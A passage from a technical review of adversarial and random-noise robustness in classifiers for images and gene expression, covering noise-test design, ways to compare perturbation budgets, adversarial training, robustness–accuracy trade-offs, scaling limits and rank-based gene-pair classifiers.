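*Hybrid tuned deep learning model for breast cancer diagnosis using genetic data* (2026) reports an accuracy of 97.46% at every noise level from 0 to 0.10, and takes this as evidence that the model can tolerate sequencing errors and batch effects. The reported accuracy, recall and F1 score exactly fit a test set of 118 samples with three errors. With so few samples, constant accuracy shows only that the number of errors did not change. The ranking of the samples did change slightly, since the area under the ROC curve (the chance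 that the model scores a random positive sample above a random negative one) varied between 0.9945 and 0.9969. The paper also searches for an "optimal augmentation level", which suggests that the noise was added to the training data. Wherever it was added, independent noise of this size does not simulate a batch effect.

What a noise test measures depends on whether researchers add the noise before or after training. *Pan-Cancer and Single-Cell Modeling of Genomic Alterations Through Gene Expression* (2019) added noise to breast-tumour profiles, then trained models to detect mutations in the gene TP53. Performance fell as the noise grew. A curve of performance against noise in this setup measures how much information about the mutation survives in the noisy data. To measure a trained classifier's tolerance, researchers must add noise only to the test samples.

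### Gene counts, dropout and repeated measurements

The number of genes an attack must alter is an L0 distance, and it depends on how much each gene's expression value may change. Fievet and colleagues changed scAnnotatR's label for one kidney cluster by altering either 15 genes slightly or 2 genes conspicuously. Such a count is an upper bound on the minimum, because a search that alters genes one after another may miss a smaller set that also changes the label.

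A dropout test measures how a classifier's accuracy changes when the sequencing machine misses molecules. The toolkit by Fievet and colleagues accepts custom changes, and they name dropout as one that users could simulate. The simplest way is to set a random share of the positive values to zero. A more realistic way is to start from the raw counts and keep each molecule with a fixed probability q, so that a gene with n molecules disappears with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.5, this probability is 50% for a gene with one molecule and 0.1% for a gene with ten, whereas zeroing random values would remove both genes equally often. The analyst then rescales the cell, classifies it again and plots accuracy against q. The test only removes molecules, so it doesn't measure the effect of stray RNA from other cells, which adds them.

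Repeated measurements of the same sample, called technical replicates, avoid the need to simulate noise. A laboratory divides each RNA sample in two, measures both halves, and counts how often the classifier gives them the same label. Measuring the halves on different platforms also captures systematic differences between technologies.

Raw agreement is misleading when one label dominates. Suppose a classifier calls 90% of samples "tumour". Two unrelated sets of such labels would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of samples by chance. An observed agreement of 91% is then only halfway from chance to perfection. The statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this as

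kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

Agreement does not imply accuracy, since the classifier may repeat the same mistake, and a fault that affects both halves equally does not lower agreement. Poor agreement between platforms can have a simple cause, such as the shifted cutoff of the ten-gene rule for breast tumours. Reporting the correlation between the paired scores alongside agreement would reveal such a shift.

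### Why raw budgets cannot be compared

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. Changing each of 20,000 genes by 0.1 log2 units, which raises or lowers their activity by about 7%, produces one with a length of 0.1 × √20,000 = 14.1. The gene-expression perturbation is eight times as long but not necessarily eight times as serious, because changing a single gene by 14.1 log2 units, or about 18,000-fold, would give the same L2 length.

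Switching to the L-infinity norm doesn't make noise tolerance comparable between images and gene expression, because 0.031 of a pixel's range and 0.1 log2 units of expression are different quantities. The units of expression data also vary between papers. A shift of 0.1 in natural-log units is 0.144 log2 units, and if each gene has been divided by its standard deviation, the size of a 0.1 shift depends on that standard deviation.

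Noise budgets are hard to compare even between image datasets. RobustBench lets each value change by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Yet a perturbation of a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image can reach an L2 length of 6.1, three and a half times the CIFAR-10 maximum, because the image has many more values.

### Three common scales

Dividing each change by the standard deviation of its pixel or gene removes the units. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a change of 8/255 is 0.13 standard deviations. Mostavi and colleagues kept only genes with a standard deviation of at least 0.8 log2 units. For a gene at that limit, a shift of 0.1 log2 units is also 0.13 standard deviations. The two perturbations are then the same size in each feature, but their Euclidean lengths still differ, at 7 for the image and 18 for the 20,000 genes.

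A gene's standard deviation depends on which samples are included. A gene that distinguishes liver from brain varies widely across a collection of tissues but hardly at all among liver cells, so the same change in its expression is small relative to the standard deviation in the first dataset and large in the second. Scaling each gene separately also doesn't account for which genes rise and fall together.

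One measure of noise tolerance compares the shortest label-flipping perturbation with the distance to the nearest sample of another class. For the linear classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues trained, the average distance to the decision boundary was twice as large for digits as for photographs. As a share of the average distance to the nearest image of another class, it was 11% for digits and 10% for photographs, so the digits' apparent advantage nearly disappears.

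Measurement noise distorts this comparison for single cells. In the earlier example with 3,000 noisy genes, two measurements of identical cells were 54 apart. If two cell types truly differ by 20, a measured cell of one type is typically √(54² + 20²) = 57.6 from a cell of the other. A perturbation of length 20 could turn one type's true profile into the other's, but it would be only 35% of the measured distance. The scale also tends to shrink as researchers add samples, because the nearest neighbours get closer.

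The **replicate noise** scale measures perturbations in units of how much each feature varies when someone measures the same thing again, for example by photographing a still scene twice or running technical replicates of a tissue sample. A classifier that changes its label under random noise of one unit is unreliable in ordinary use, whether its input is an image or an expression profile. Replicate noise is therefore the most meaningful of the three scales for comparing random errors, but many datasets contain no replicates.

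Replicate noise is less suitable as a limit on attackers, because an attacker can choose changes that add up across features, whereas replicate noise mostly cancels. If a linear classifier gives 20,000 genes equal weights, an attacker who moves each gene by only a tenth of its replicate noise can shift the score 14 times as far as measuring the sample again typically would. A fair comparison between domains requires the size of the change per feature, its total effect on the score, and whether its direction was random or chosen.

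### A ranking of medical tables and MNIST

In June 2026, a paper put medical tables and images on a single list. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, trained one small network for each of five datasets. Two contain a single input and 31 rows: cancer death rates in the United States by year, and flu vaccination rates. The others are a heart-disease table, a table of measurements from breast-cancer cell images, and MNIST. The method has four steps:

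1. Add Gaussian noise to each numeric input, with a standard deviation of σ times that input's own. Repeat this many times and take the error that 95% of the runs stay below.
2. Divide it by the error without noise.
3. Repeat for σ from 0 to 1 and fit an S-shaped curve to the results.
4. Rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1. The robustness index is the average share of the σ range over which a dataset's curve lies below each of the others.

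The first two columns of results below come from the paper, and the last follows from its fitted curves.

| Dataset | Inputs | Robustness index | σ at which the error doubles | Error at σ = 1, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 1 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 94 |
| Flu vaccination | 1 | 0.66 | 0.073 | 52 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Heart disease | 28 | 0.28 | above 1 | 1.9 |
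| MNIST | 784 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 29 |

Levene and Harris conclude that the cancer-deaths network is the most robust and the MNIST network the least. But the cancer-deaths network's error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's and ends up 94 times as large as it started. The index doesn't reflect this increase because step 4 removes the height of the curves. At σ = 1, the cancer-deaths curve has reached only 39% of its very high ceiling, while the heart-disease curve has reached 78% of its low ceiling.

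Using the doubling point instead nearly reverses the order, but this measure depends heavily on the starting error. For the three classification datasets, the error is a score based on the predicted probabilities, and a network that always gave two classes equal probability would score 0.25. The heart-disease network starts at 0.106, so even a complete loss of information would raise its error only about 2.4-fold. The breast-cancer network starts at 0.020, so the same loss would raise its error about twelvefold. At σ = 1, the breast-cancer network still has the lower error, at 0.11 compared with 0.21 for the heart-disease network.

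The noise is proportional to each input's standard deviation, so differences in units cannot explain the ranking. Recording time in months instead of years would change nothing, but the range of the data does matter. The 31 consecutive years in the cancer-deaths data have a standard deviation of about 9 years, so the noise that doubles the error typically shifts the date by half a year. A table covering twice as many years would have twice the standard deviation, and the same half-year shift would correspond to half the σ.

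The number of inputs is a more serious alternative explanation. The index falls almost steadily as the number of inputs rises from 1 to 784, with only the breast-cancer and heart-disease tables out of order. At the same σ, the noise vector for an MNIST image can be up to 28 times as long, in standard deviations, as the one for a one-input table.

Levene and Harris also ran tests in which they added noise to each value only with probability p. These tests show the effect of changing the number of noisy inputs while keeping the network the same.

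| Share of values with noise (p) | Breast cancer: σ at doubling | Breast cancer: σ × √p | MNIST: σ at doubling | MNIST: σ × √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.605 | 0.303 | 0.465 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.433 | 0.306 | 0.282 | 0.199 |
| 75% | 0.351 | 0.304 | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| 100% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

The total length of the noise is proportional to σ × √p. For the breast-cancer network, this product is almost constant at the point where the error doubles, so the total length determines when that happens, and the tolerable σ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√p. For MNIST, the tolerable σ falls even faster as noise is added to more inputs. The number of noisy inputs alone can therefore change the measured tolerance a great deal.

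This does not prove that the number of inputs caused the ranking. Extra inputs can also carry extra information. For example, 30 independent readings of one quantity would make a classifier more tolerant of noise, because their errors average out. The five datasets also differ in other ways. The top two on the list involve predicting a number rather than a class, and Levene and Harris tested those two networks on the same data used to train them because the datasets were so small. They could isolate the effect of the number of inputs by training networks on the same digits at several resolutions and reporting the unscaled error at each noise level.

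## What makes classifiers more tolerant, and at what cost

Each explanation of why small perturbations flip labels suggests a remedy. If a network relies on weak patterns, training that makes those patterns useless should help. If a boundary tilts because there are too few data to constrain it, more data should reduce the tilt. A remedy's success is usually only weak evidence for the explanation behind it, because most remedies change several things at once.

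### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training solves the min–max problem introduced with the attacks: it lowers the average loss on the most damaging perturbations. Mądry and colleagues did this by repeating four steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current network, from a random start within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels.
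4. Move the weights a small step that lowers this loss, then take the next batch.

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although the attacker would choose different ones after the weights changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Under those conditions, a step that lowers the loss on the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because a ReLU has a corner at zero and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

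Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives its accuracy under several attacks with the same budget.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
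| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinary network | 86.0% |

In the last two rows, perturbations computed on an ordinary network lower this network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while those computed on another adversarially trained copy lower it by 23. An adversarially trained network therefore relies little on the patterns that an attacker reverses in an ordinary one, as the feature account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts. The 23-point drop shows that the two adversarially trained networks still share weaknesses of their own.

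The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large budget, the network learned to recognise the narrow range of perturbations this method produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Testing with a weak attack can also make a defence look far better than it is. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier network whose designers reported 70% accuracy with an ε of 0.7, but tested it only with the fast gradient sign method. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey by changing each pixel by up to 0.5. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

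Later work raised the CIFAR-10 score mainly by using more images and more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same budget of 8/255, up from a previous best of 71.07%. The network labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, but an attacker could still flip about a fifth of those correct labels.

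### Lost accuracy on unaltered inputs

The best ordinary networks label nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so that robustness lowers clean accuracy by about six points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a fairly simple setting.

For example, suppose a classifier has two kinds of input, and the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. One strong input has the same sign as the label 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to reverse. The other 10,000 inputs are weak. Each averages 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently. Each weak input is almost useless alone, but their sum averages 300 for label +1 and −300 for label −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. If the attacker can change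 every input by 0.06, they can shift the average from 300 to −300, or the reverse, and the sign of the sum is then almost always wrong.

This holds for any way of combining the inputs. The strong input is misleading in 5% of cases, and a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can get at most a fifth of those wrong. In the other four-fifths or more, it must follow the weak inputs against the strong one. The attack makes an example whose strong input is correct look just like a misleading case from the opposite class, so the classifier mislabels at least four-fifths of such examples. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%, while a classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

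The conflict depends on two assumptions: no pattern that the attacker can't reverse is more than 95% accurate, and the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse the weak patterns. Photographs may not meet the first assumption, since people label most of them correctly without relying on such weak patterns. Between 2017 and 2024, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks rose from 87.3% to 93.68%, and their robust accuracy also rose. Much of the early loss in clean accuracy therefore came from the training method, not the task.

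*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) looked for a trade-off across 18 existing ImageNet networks. It fitted this formula to the perturbations that forced a label the network considered least likely:

L-infinity distance = (4.3 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5) / 100

As accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the distance falls to about a third of its value. The formula reaches zero at an accuracy of 86%, so it cannot hold for networks much more accurate than those it was fitted to. It also compares networks of different designs, so it is poor evidence of how much accuracy any one network would lose through adversarial training. The paper suggests that a network that learns to separate similar breeds of dog must become more sensitive to small differences, and that this sensitivity helps the attacker.

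### More training examples

A robust rule can also take more examples to learn than an accurate one, even when a rule that is both robust and accurate exists. Schmidt and colleagues studied this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their main model, each class is a bell curve with the same spread in every input, and the two class averages are exact opposites. They chose the spread so that a single training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy.

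Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the averages as its weights. The attacker may change every input by 0.5.

| Training examples | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
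| 4 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | about 79% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 99.6% |

With one training example, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the weight's true value of 1. On unaltered inputs this noise mostly cancels, but the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of the weight, so the effects of the noise add up. Averaging over more examples shrinks the noise and removes this advantage.

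If the number of inputs grows sixteenfold, the spread can double before one example stops being enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness at that doubled spread takes about four times as many examples. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) restates the general result that, under L-infinity perturbations, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. The theorem applies to this bell-curve model, and real classes do not vary equally in all directions. But the mechanism resembles boundary tilting, so it should also affect gene-expression classifiers trained on few patients.

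### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues found that network size matters more for adversarial training than for ordinary training. On MNIST, their smallest networks learned to recognise digits when trained on unaltered images, but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A decision boundary that has to avoid a whole box around each image can need a more complicated shape than one that only has to separate the images.

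Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a theoretical reason to expect a need for size. Their law concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the most its output can change per unit of L2 distance. A score with a small Lipschitz constant and a large margin keeps the boundary far away. For n training examples with d inputs each and a model with p adjustable parameters, the law reads

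Lipschitz constant ≥ a fixed number × √(n · d / p)

Fitting n training examples perfectly takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly n · d, where d is the number of inputs per example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n · d is about 154 million. Under the law, a network with a hundredth as many parameters must be at least ten times as steep as the minimum for a network with 154 million. For the 96 patients and 5,852 genes that Ein-Dor and colleagues analysed, n · d is only about 560,000.

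The law rests on several assumptions. The model must fit the training labels more closely than the noise in them warrants. Its output must depend smoothly on its weights, and the weights must not be astronomically large. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure described earlier: any function that changes slowly stays close to its average for almost every input. (A mixture of several such distributions is also allowed.)

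Isoperimetry is the assumption most open to doubt for real data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), a general bound for inputs in a limited region is of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, which barely constrains the size of the network.

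The law gives the number of parameters a smooth fit needs, but a network with enough of them may still be steep. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with tens of millions of parameters have a robust accuracy of zero.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the combined effect of size and data by adversarially training CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images. They described the results with a formula of this form:

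loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images, and it depends on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

The formula helped them use computation more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, beat an earlier one with 267 million by about one percentage point. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation used for the 73.71% network, so the forecast extrapolates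 far beyond the data.

To find out why accuracy should level off below 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, the average person would score 90.46% on the attacked test set. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four labellers could still recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, as when a horse had come to look like another animal.

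A perturbation of 8/255 can change what an image shows if the attacker computes it on a sufficiently robust network. The definitions of Diochnos and colleagues nearly coincide for ordinary networks and photographs, but they give different results in this case. RobustBench compares the network's answer with the original label, so it can count an answer as an error when that label no longer fits the image. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

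The human score agrees with the predicted limit, but this is only weak evidence for the prediction because the score comes from three raters, all on the team that made it. The score also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than the raters.

### Training with random noise

Adding random noise to training images takes much less computation than attacking them, and it makes networks more tolerant of random noise. It does little against perturbations chosen to cause errors. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 in every weak input shifts their sum by about 6, while the sum already varies by 100. The sum stays 99.86% accurate, so training on noisy copies doesn't train the classifier to stop using the weak inputs. A chosen change of 0.06 per input shifts the sum by 600, enough to make it usually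 indicate the wrong label, so training on such changes does teach the classifier to stop using them.

Comparing distances leads to the same conclusion. As in randomised smoothing, 99% of noisy copies keep their label if a flat boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away, so when training uses noise of 0.1 per value, an L2 distance of 0.23 is enough. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per value allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. Pushing the boundary that far would take noise of about 0.75 per value, which is three times the standard deviation of the pixels and hides most of the picture.

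Sutton and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 networks with even large random perturbations did not make them much harder to attack, but greatly reduced their accuracy. They suggest reducing the number of inputs before training with noise. For a classifier that uses 50 genes with equal weights, a perturbation with signs chosen to change the label is only 7 times as effective as one with random signs, so noise training should protect it better than it protects a network that uses 20,000 genes.

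### Structured noise and lateral inhibition

Noise can be better targeted if it imitates the changes that mislead the network. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they took from the variable responses of neurons in the visual cortex. They altered training images, recorded how activity in one layer of a network changed, and measured which units changed together. They then added Gaussian noise with the same pattern of correlations to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

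A small network for Fashion-MNIST was tested on attacks and on natural distortions. In each test, the noise imitated the kind of change the network then faced. The table compares this noise with independent noise of the same total strength.

| Change to the test images | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, ε = 0.16 | 0% | 4% | 33% |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.16 | 6% | 59% | 75% |
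| Motion blur | 30% | 29% | 64% |
| Rotation | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Gaussian pixel noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |

Noise modelled on one gradient attack also protected against other attacks, and noise modelled on the network's response to random pixel noise worked almost as well. But noise modelled on one natural distortion seldom helped with another. For example, a network prepared for motion blur became only a little more tolerant of rotation.

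Adversarial training still protected better against attacks, with 74% accuracy under PGD at an ε of 0.1, compared with 57% for correlated noise. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. Athalye and colleagues showed that random choices inside a classifier can make an attack's gradients unreliable, so an attack that averages its gradient over many draws of the noise might lower the 33%.

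In *ConwayNet* (November 2026), Cohen and Gilmore changed the network instead of the training images. Their design borrows from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. For each unit in a layer, a rule that training cannot alter averages the activity of eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input, then strengthens or weakens the unit according to that average and the unit's own state. They call this lateral inhibition.

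Cohen and Gilmore tested the rule on three kinds of random pixel noise: Gaussian noise, the counting noise of a camera, and dead or stuck pixels. A small convolutional network for MNIST averaged 91.7% accuracy under noise with the rule and 76.4% without it. A larger network for CIFAR-10 gained less than ten points, and a network that treats pixels as a graph lost accuracy under counting noise. The rule also lowered accuracy on clean images by up to five points in some networks. In another test, they pasted bright squares onto digits. A 10-by-10-pixel square flipped 17.0% of correct labels with the rule and 21.3% without it.

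These results cannot show how well the network would withstand a gradient attack, because neither the noise nor the position of the squares was chosen to fool it. Averaging would probably help less against such an attack. It reduces eight independent errors by a factor of about 2.8, but if an attacker pushes all eight neighbours in the same direction, the average passes the change on in full. Just blending a blurred copy of each layer's input into its output gave 87.2% to 90.9% under the same noise, which suggests that averaging accounts for most of the tolerance.

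### Gene-expression data with few samples

The standard advice for making image networks more tolerant is to train them on more data. When a study has only 96 patients, researchers have to make the classifier more tolerant by using a simpler rule or cleaner inputs.

The simplest kind of rule, a top-scoring pair classifier, compares two genes. For every pair of genes, it calculates how often gene A is higher than gene B in each class, then keeps the pair whose frequencies differ most between the classes. It labels a new sample only by which of the two genes is higher, with no weights or cutoff. The table compares such a rule with one based on whether A exceeds B by more than 5 molecules.

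| Sample | Gene A | Gene B | A − B above 5? | A above B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 36 | no | yes |
| Every value doubled | 80 | 72 | yes | yes |
| A falls by 3, B rises by 3 | 37 | 39 | no | no |

Doubling every value, as might happen if a machine captured twice as many molecules, flips the first rule's label but not the rank rule's. Taking logarithms, or applying any other transformation that keeps all the genes in order, doesn't change the rank rule's label either. But A and B are close, so changing each by 3 molecules can reverse their order and flip the label. Counting noise alone would reverse their order in about three out of ten repeat measurements. If A were 400 and B 36, an attacker would have to change each by a factor of more than three to reverse their order.

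A classifier can let several gene pairs vote on the label. If nine pairs each have expression levels as close as 40 and 36, and their errors are independent, noise reverses the majority about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single pair. An attacker still needs to reverse the order within only five pairs, which takes small changes to at most ten genes. Voting therefore protects far better against random changes than against deliberate ones, as does adding up many weak inputs.

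A rank rule has few parameters to overfit, but the search for the best pair can still select one that separates the classes only by chance. 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. With ten patients in each class and purely random data, about 380 of those pairs would separate the classes perfectly. With 20 patients in each class, the expected number falls below 0.001. Ranks also suit bulk samples better than single cells, where dropout often leaves both genes at zero, so the rule can't classify the cell.

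Attacks by Fievet and colleagues showed that random forests resist single extreme values but not moderate changes to hundreds of genes. Results from other medical data are mixed. In *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, Yang, Yang and colleagues searched for the shortest label-flipping perturbation using only the classifier's outputs. On five chest X-rays, the perturbations they found had an average L2 size of 10.7 for a random forest and 1.7 for ResNet18, but on five images of bowel tissue the averages were 19 for the forest and 23 for ResNet18. The forest was much less accurate on the X-rays (84.7% against 94.3%). On heartbeat recordings, flipping the forest's labels took slightly larger perturbations than flipping those of a convolutional network. Each distance is an upper bound on the shortest one, and five images are too few to rank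 the methods.

Outlier filtering removes or limits implausible values before classification. A filter that checks each gene separately misses moderate changes spread over many genes, but one that accounts for how genes vary together can detect some of them. In the earlier example with 100 cell-cycle genes, an ordinary profile has a Mahalanobis distance of about 10 from the average. Raising half the genes by 0.3 and lowering the rest by the same amount would increase that distance to about 17, which is easy to detect, although no single gene looks unusual. The analyst needs well over 100 samples to estimate the correlations between genes, and an attacker who knows the filter can look for changes that pass it.

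Batch correction by subtracting averages can introduce errors. Suppose a gene averages 5 in tumours and 3 in healthy tissue, and a new hospital's equipment adds 1 to every reading. If half of the hospital's samples are tumours, subtracting its average of 5 correctly puts tumours at +1 and healthy tissue at −1. If all of its samples are tumours, their average is 6, and subtracting it puts them at 0, midway between the classes. A rank rule doesn't need an average, so it can label a single patient from a new hospital. It can fail if the equipment raises the reading of one gene in the pair more than the other. For example, a 20% rise in gene B alone takes it from 36 to 43, above gene A.

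### What the remedies reveal about causes

Training with random noise does not make networks much harder to attack, but adversarial training does. This fits better with networks adding up many weak patterns than with overfitting as the main cause of fragility, since random noise leaves the sum almost unchanged while chosen perturbations reverse it. Noise reduces overfitting fairly well, because it stops a network from relying on the exact values of its training images, so it should have helped much more if overfitting were the main cause.

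The success of adversarial training also shows that high dimensionality cannot fully explain why small perturbations flip labels. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to 73.71% without removing any of the 3,072 inputs. High dimensionality may still make robustness harder to learn. In the model that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, a robust classifier exists for any number of inputs, but learning it takes more examples as the number of inputs grows.

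Adversarially trained networks differ from ordinary ones in too many ways to attribute their tolerance of perturbations to one cause. In the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues, the robust networks assigned a narrower range of images to each class and were less confident in their correct answers on CIFAR-10, typically 60% to 70% compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. Adversarial training also reduces superposition in toy models, so we cannot tell from its success whether overlapping features or weak ones made ordinary networks vulnerable.

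The errors that remain in more tolerant networks differ from those of ordinary ones. An attack on an ordinary network leaves a picture that looks the same to a person, but more than a quarter of the successful attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' network produced images that the labellers no longer recognised as the original class. When a network no longer relies on most of the patterns that people cannot see, an attacker has to alter some visible ones.
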